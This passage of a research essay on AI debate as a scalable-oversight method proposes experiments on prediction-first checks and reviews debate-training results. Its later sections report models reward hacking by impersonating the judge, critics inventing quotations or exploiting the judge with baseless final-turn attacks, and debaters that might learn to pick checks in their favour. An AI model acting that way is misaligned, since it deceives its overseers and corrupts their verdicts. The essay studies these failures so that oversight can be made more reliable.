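| One debater wins by showing two favorable facts from the same group, with facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in the other | 4 |
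| Both debaters show one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater shows a fact, then the other replies with one | 3 |
| One debater lists three facts, and the other wins by refuting any of them | 0 |

Putting the facts into two groups helps because a debater with three favorable facts must have at least two in the same group, while a debater with two usually has one in each. Restricting which facts count therefore gives the judge more information from the same number of facts.

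The last rule never leads to a mistake, even though the judge verifies at most one fact. A debater who deserves to win can list three favorable facts, and the opponent can't refute any of them. A debater who doesn't deserve to win has at most two favorable facts, so at least one item on the list must be false, and the opponent can show that it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea when they let the opponent choose which step of a computation the judge verifies.

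A good rule for prediction-first checks may be for the debater to list the results its case needs and for the opponent to choose which one to check. If 19 of 20 listed results were wrong, a dishonest debater couldn't then have only the correct one checked, because the opponent would choose one of the 19. However, the opponent has to know where the weak point is, which isn't always possible in a long argument.

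Sometimes the opponent doesn't know, or there is no opponent. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a single speaker who always wants the listener to say yes. In one example, the speaker has two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener should say yes only if the scores add up to at least 1, but can verify only one of them.

The listener could ask the speaker to report both scores and then verify one at random. A speaker who doesn't deserve a yes can tell the truth about one score and exaggerate the other, and the check will miss the exaggeration half the time. Since half of all speakers don't deserve a yes, the listener is wrong a quarter of the time. The listener could do as well without hearing from the speaker, by checking the first score and saying yes if it is at least 1/2.

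The listener does better by requiring the speaker to show one score of at least 2/3. The listener is then wrong only a sixth of the time, rejecting some speakers with two middling scores who should be accepted and accepting some with one high score and one very low one who should be rejected. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better in this example.

In other cases, the judge should choose at random what to check. Suppose a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Neither testimony is informative alone, so asking the lawyer to choose a witness achieves little. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the judge should ask the lawyer to report both testimonies, then question one of the witnesses at random.

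When each result supports the case separately, a debate could let the debater show one strong result, as in the first example, but set a high standard for it. When the case depends on a combination of results, the executor could choose one at random from the debater's list. Both models assume that verification never makes mistakes, and the experiment with invented worlds shows how much can go wrong when it does.

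### Does the honest debater keep an advantage?

An honest debater's objections seem to help judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that adding a critic improved verdicts in five of eight pairings of debater and judge models. Judges approved fewer wrong answers and weren't significantly more likely to reject right ones. But the critics could choose which side to take, so none was told to attack a correct answer. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a dishonest debater can also demand checks.

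Suppose each debater in the 20-junction example may look at all the results and show one. The debater with the wrong answer will have a supporting result to show about 64% of the time, and the debater with the right answer almost always will. When both can show a supporting result, the judge learns nothing about who is right, so showing one check each helps the honest debater only in the other 36% of debates, roughly.

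The honest debater's advantage is larger if each side has to show several supporting results. The table gives the chance that the dishonest debater can do so, assuming the 20 results are independent.

| Chance that each result misleads | One result required | Three required | Eight required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 79% | 3% |

The honest debater can almost always show eight results in both cases. Requiring more results therefore works well when many checks are easy to run and each is usually right, but not when the truth is hard to check, because an honest debater with only one good check would also fail the requirement.

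A rule requiring several results also fails if the results are all wrong for the same reason. If the police began recording minor collisions in the year the lights went off, accidents could appear to rise at every junction. The dishonest debater could then show as many misleading results as the rules required, and the honest debater would have to persuade the judge that the records had changed.

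## How should the protocol be tested, in single debates and in training?

An experiment that only compared prediction-first debate with ordinary debate would be hard to interpret. If judges did better in prediction-first debate, the improvement might come from making predictions or from seeing the check results, which judges of an ordinary debate never see. To separate the two effects, researchers need at least four groups of judges, or arms. Nobody has run this experiment, so the design below is a proposal.

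### Four versions of the same debate

| Arm | What happens after the opening arguments |
|---|---|
| Plain debate | The debaters go on arguing, with no check |
| Check shown | The judge reads the check and its result together |
| Postdiction | The judge reads the check and its result, then says what they would have predicted |
| Prediction first | The judge reads the check, records a prediction, then sees the result |

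Every arm should use the same questions and opening arguments. The three arms with a check should also share the same check, result and closing arguments. Elasky and colleagues similarly kept the proposed answer fixed across debate and consultancy. The plain debate should include an extra exchange of arguments that takes about as long to read as the check in the other arms.

With shared closing arguments, the debaters can't respond to a particular judge's prediction. An honest debater who knew the prediction could explain where the judge's intuition went wrong. But if debaters saw the judge's thinking in only one arm, nobody could tell whether the prediction had helped the judge or the debaters. A second experiment could separately test the effect of showing debaters the prediction.

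Suppose judges are right 60% of the time after plain debate, 68% when they also see the check's result, 69% when they see the result and then consider what they would have expected (postdiction), and 71% when they predict the result before seeing it. Of the 11 percentage points between plain debate and prediction, 8 come from seeing the result. Another 1 may come from thinking about what to expect, which judges do in both the postdiction and prediction arms. The remaining 2 come from committing to an answer beforehand. Someone who ran only the plain debate and prediction arms would wrongly credit all 11 points to predicting.

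The check-shown arm therefore matters most. Showing judges the result is also the way to use a check that takes the least effort, so if it works as well as prediction first, a debate can do that and ask for predictions only when someone wants to audit the judge. The postdiction arm can also measure the judges' hindsight bias, which is how much closer their postdictions are to the true results than predictions of the same checks, if they are closer at all.

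If judges in the check-shown arm read about the check before they see its result, they may silently predict the result, which would shrink the difference between the arms. The check and its result should therefore appear on the same screen. All four arms should ask for a verdict before the check, so that any anchoring affects them equally. The main experiment should not ask judges how likely each result would be if each debater were right, because answering makes them think through the linking claim, which could help by itself. A fifth arm could include this question to test its effect.

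### Questions on which intuition is sometimes right

If the experiment used only questions whose correct answers are counterintuitive, judges could score 100% by always voting against their intuition. The experiment should therefore include about as many questions where intuition is right, which would lower that strategy's score to about 50%.

Pairs of similar questions would work best. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, most people answer incorrectly when the host knows where the car is, but correctly when he opens a door at random. If a stone holds an ice cube above the surface of the water, most people correctly expect the water to rise when the ice melts. A judge who has only learned that "ice puzzles have surprising answers" will get this question wrong.

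A separate group of people should first answer the questions without a debate, to establish which answers are counterintuitive. Researchers shouldn't instead pick out the judges who started with a wrong answer and count how many improved, because half of those judges would end up right if they flipped a coin. Researchers have to compare the arms of the experiment and include each judge's first answer, whatever it was.

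The checks should also vary. If every result favored the honest debater, a judge who believed every check without thinking would appear to perform very well. Some checks should be irrelevant, like the number of fines for running red lights, and a few should favor the wrong side by chance or because of a bad assumption.

### What to measure

Verdict accuracy is the main outcome, but calibration also matters, because a wrong verdict does more damage when the judge is certain of it. Earlier experiments gave different results on how far to trust a confident judge. Liu and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7, the highest ratings, were right less than half the time. Most of those judges had read a debate in which one side used rhetoric aimed at their biases. Carro and colleagues found confidence more informative. Accuracy after debate was 61% among all the judges they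 pooled for this analysis and 75% among the most confident 28%.

The judges should then answer a related question without help, some immediately and some a week later. After a debate about the ordinary Monty Hall problem, one follow-up could have 100 doors, of which the host opens 98. Another could have a host who opens doors at random. A judge who understood the debate would say that switching nearly always wins with 100 doors and makes no difference with the random host. A judge who had only learned to switch would get the random-host question wrong.

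Researchers should also record how long each judge takes. If judges take 12 minutes when they predict the check's result first and 10 minutes when they are simply shown it, the same budget pays for 20% more judges without the prediction step. Those extra judges may improve accuracy more than the prediction step does. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy after debate was 65.3%, nearly 8 percentage points higher than for judges working alone.

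### How many judgments?

The number of judgments each arm needs depends on the size of the difference that researchers hope to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies in two arms, each arm needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgments. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 60% to 70%, the formula gives 353, and a slightly more exact version gives about 355. Four arms would then need about 1,420 judgments.

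That is enough to measure the value of the evidence if that value is large, but probably not enough to measure the value of predicting. Detecting a 7-point difference, like the one between predicting and only watching in the Harvard physics demonstrations, would take about 620 judgments per arm. Detecting the 3-point difference in the invented results above would take about 3,700. It would make sense to put most of the judges into the check-shown and prediction-first arms. It would also make sense to name that comparison as the main one beforehand, because four arms allow six comparisons and one of them may well look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison, including those the user doesn't report.

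The formula assumes that each judgment is independent. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, which is the cleanest arrangement but uses a lot of people. If each person judges several, their judgments will tend to resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives the standard correction, which multiplies the required number of judgments by

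1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten debates per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each arm then needs about 675 judgments, but only 68 people to make them. Each person should stay in one arm, because someone who has got used to predicting may keep doing it silently.

Judgments of the same question also resemble one another. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for this become unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups, so the experiment should use at least 50 questions.

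### What changes with AI judges

Asking an AI judge the same question again costs almost nothing, so it is easy to collect thousands of judgments that contain very little information. Suppose eight copies of a model each judge 50 debates, and the correlation between copies judging the same debate is 0.8. The correction factor is 6.6, so the 400 judgments are worth about 61 independent ones. If the copies always agreed, the judgments would be worth 50. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this as a sliding scale between complete agreement and independence, and shows how to calculate the uncertainty anywhere on it.

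One big advantage of AI judges is that a fresh copy remembers nothing, so the same model can judge the same debate in all four arms. Researchers can average the copies' verdicts for each question and compare the arms question by question. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the uncertainty of such a comparison depends only on how much the differences vary between questions. Suppose that on 15% of questions the judge is right when it predicts first but wrong when it is just shown the check, and that the reverse is true on 5%. About 150 questions would be enough to detect the 10-point difference, instead of 355 in each arm.

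Detecting small effects still takes many questions. Elasky and colleagues used almost 1,000 programming problems, but in the two pairings where debate made no measurable difference, they could rule out only benefits larger than about 3 to 5 points. The experiment should also include several judge models, because even a precise result from one may not hold for others.

The AI judge should have the same amount of space to reason in every arm of the experiment. Otherwise, a judge that has to predict the check's result might do better only because it spent longer working through the disputed step.

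### When the debaters learn

All of these experiments keep the debaters fixed. If verdicts become training rewards, the debaters will change, and a check that helped judges at first may stop helping as training continues. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that researchers had shown that debate could make the supervisor more accurate, but that their goal was to train more accurate models.

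*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the main evidence at the time. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories that the judge hadn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but didn't rise when the researchers trained consultants instead. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer. This is encouraging for checks, because debaters trained to win used more evidence that could be verified. Rebuttals seemed to contribute little, since judges were just as accurate after debates with only one turn.

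*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether debate training produces better answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's ratings are the reward, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

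When the model presented solutions to the judge without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such text. In the debate version, a critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

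The critic also needed a length limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge was biased toward longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The paper concludes that without some restriction like this, debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge.

Two further results suggest where checks could help. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. A program that searched the solution for the quoted words would have caught the inventions. The researchers also trained a critic using the right answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.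 Prediction-first checks are meant to solve a similar problem. An obvious next experiment is to let that critic name a calculation whose result the judge must predict, and see whether it learns faster than a critic that can only show the result.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh and baseless objections. In some debates, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving, presumably because correct ones were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. Better solutions therefore don't prove that the judge is working well. A faulty judge may be tolerable if only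 the trained model will be used, but not if people intend to rely on the judge's verdicts.

More elaborate rules can still create bad incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### A cheaper test before training

Researchers can imitate some of the pressure of training by having a debater write many versions of a speech and keeping the one the judge likes best. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites an experiment of this kind by Gould and colleagues, in which adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic as well produced little further improvement.

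The same method would work for checks. A debater could propose 16 checks, run them all in private, and present the one that moves the judge furthest toward its side. If verdicts get worse as the number of private checks grows from 1 to 4 to 16, training is likely to make them worse too. If verdicts don't get worse, the result is less conclusive, because this method finds only tactics the model already uses occasionally, while training can develop new ones.

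### Should the judge be trained as well?

In 2026, researchers repeated the pixel experiment from the original debate paper and varied how well the debaters played. The judge saw four of an image's 36 squares and had to say which of ten classes the image belonged to. A program chose the squares by searching through the possible moves. To weaken a debater, the researchers had it pick at random from its better moves instead of always playing the best one, a method called quantilization.

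When the judge had learned only from random squares, consultants' accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points between the weakest and strongest consultants, depending on the set of images. Debaters' accuracy changed much less, ranging from a 4-point drop to a 2-point gain. But even at its best, debate was less than 3 points better than averaging the judge's guesses over random squares. When the researchers trained judges on the debates, debate no longer did meaningfully better than consultancy. In this setting, debate seems to have helped mainly by protecting a judge that was easy to exploit.

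Predictions might be a similar kind of protection. An experiment on prediction-first checks should therefore include both judges trained on the protocol and untrained ones. If predicting helps only the untrained judges, training the judge may be simpler than having it predict.

The researchers also argued that a judge should be trained on exactly the quantity the protocol is meant to produce. In one version, they trained the judge to say only whether the debater's answer was right, instead of giving a probability to each of the ten classes. The judge's training score improved steadily, but the accuracy of the answers mostly fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. Such a judge can be accurate without being useful, because when nearly every answer is wrong it only has to reject them all.

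If the purpose of the protocol is a correct verdict, training should reward the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer, using questions whose answers are known. The judge's predictions of check results are easy to score, but rewarding them would train the judge to predict checks rather than to reach correct verdicts.

### What to watch during training

The four arms can become four kinds of training run, each starting from the same model. Each run now counts as one sample, because two runs with identical settings can turn out differently by chance. Testing one trained model on thousands of questions therefore doesn't make up for having trained only one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* combined three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic, which is few, but better than a single run of each.

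During training, a debater could learn to pick checks that come out in its favor whether or not it is right, and researchers might not notice. Suppose that early on, its checks come out in its favor 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 4. Later, the figures are 85% and 70%. The results may surprise the judge as much as before, but the ratio has fallen to about 1.2, so a favorable result is now only weak evidence that the debater is right. Researchers can catch this by including questions with known answers and tracking the ratio separately from the judge's surprise.

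Testers should also count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, since the critic trained by Wells and colleagues mainly caused wrong rejections. Changes in the judge's writing can be a warning sign. In the mathematics runs without a critic, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as its evaluations became more superficial. In a prediction-first debate, the equivalent would be a judge that stops examining the linking claim and just reports who won the check.

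A second judge that is not used in training can show whether debaters are becoming more informative or only better at persuading the training judge. Arnesen and colleagues compared the win rates of successive versions of each model under their trained judge and under an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

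Win rates between two current debaters are a poor measure of progress, because they can look the same whether both sides are improving or neither is. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers also matched debaters against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents, and found that progress had mostly stopped about 40% of the way through. In a protocol with checks, the same comparison could show whether newer dishonest debaters still find ways to beat older honest ones.

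Finally, the trained model should answer new questions with no debate and no executor. Some of these should be questions that no quick check can settle, but whose answers the researchers know from slower work, such as a long clinical trial. A model could learn to be accurate only on questions where a check might expose its errors, and testing it only on quickly checkable questions would not reveal this.
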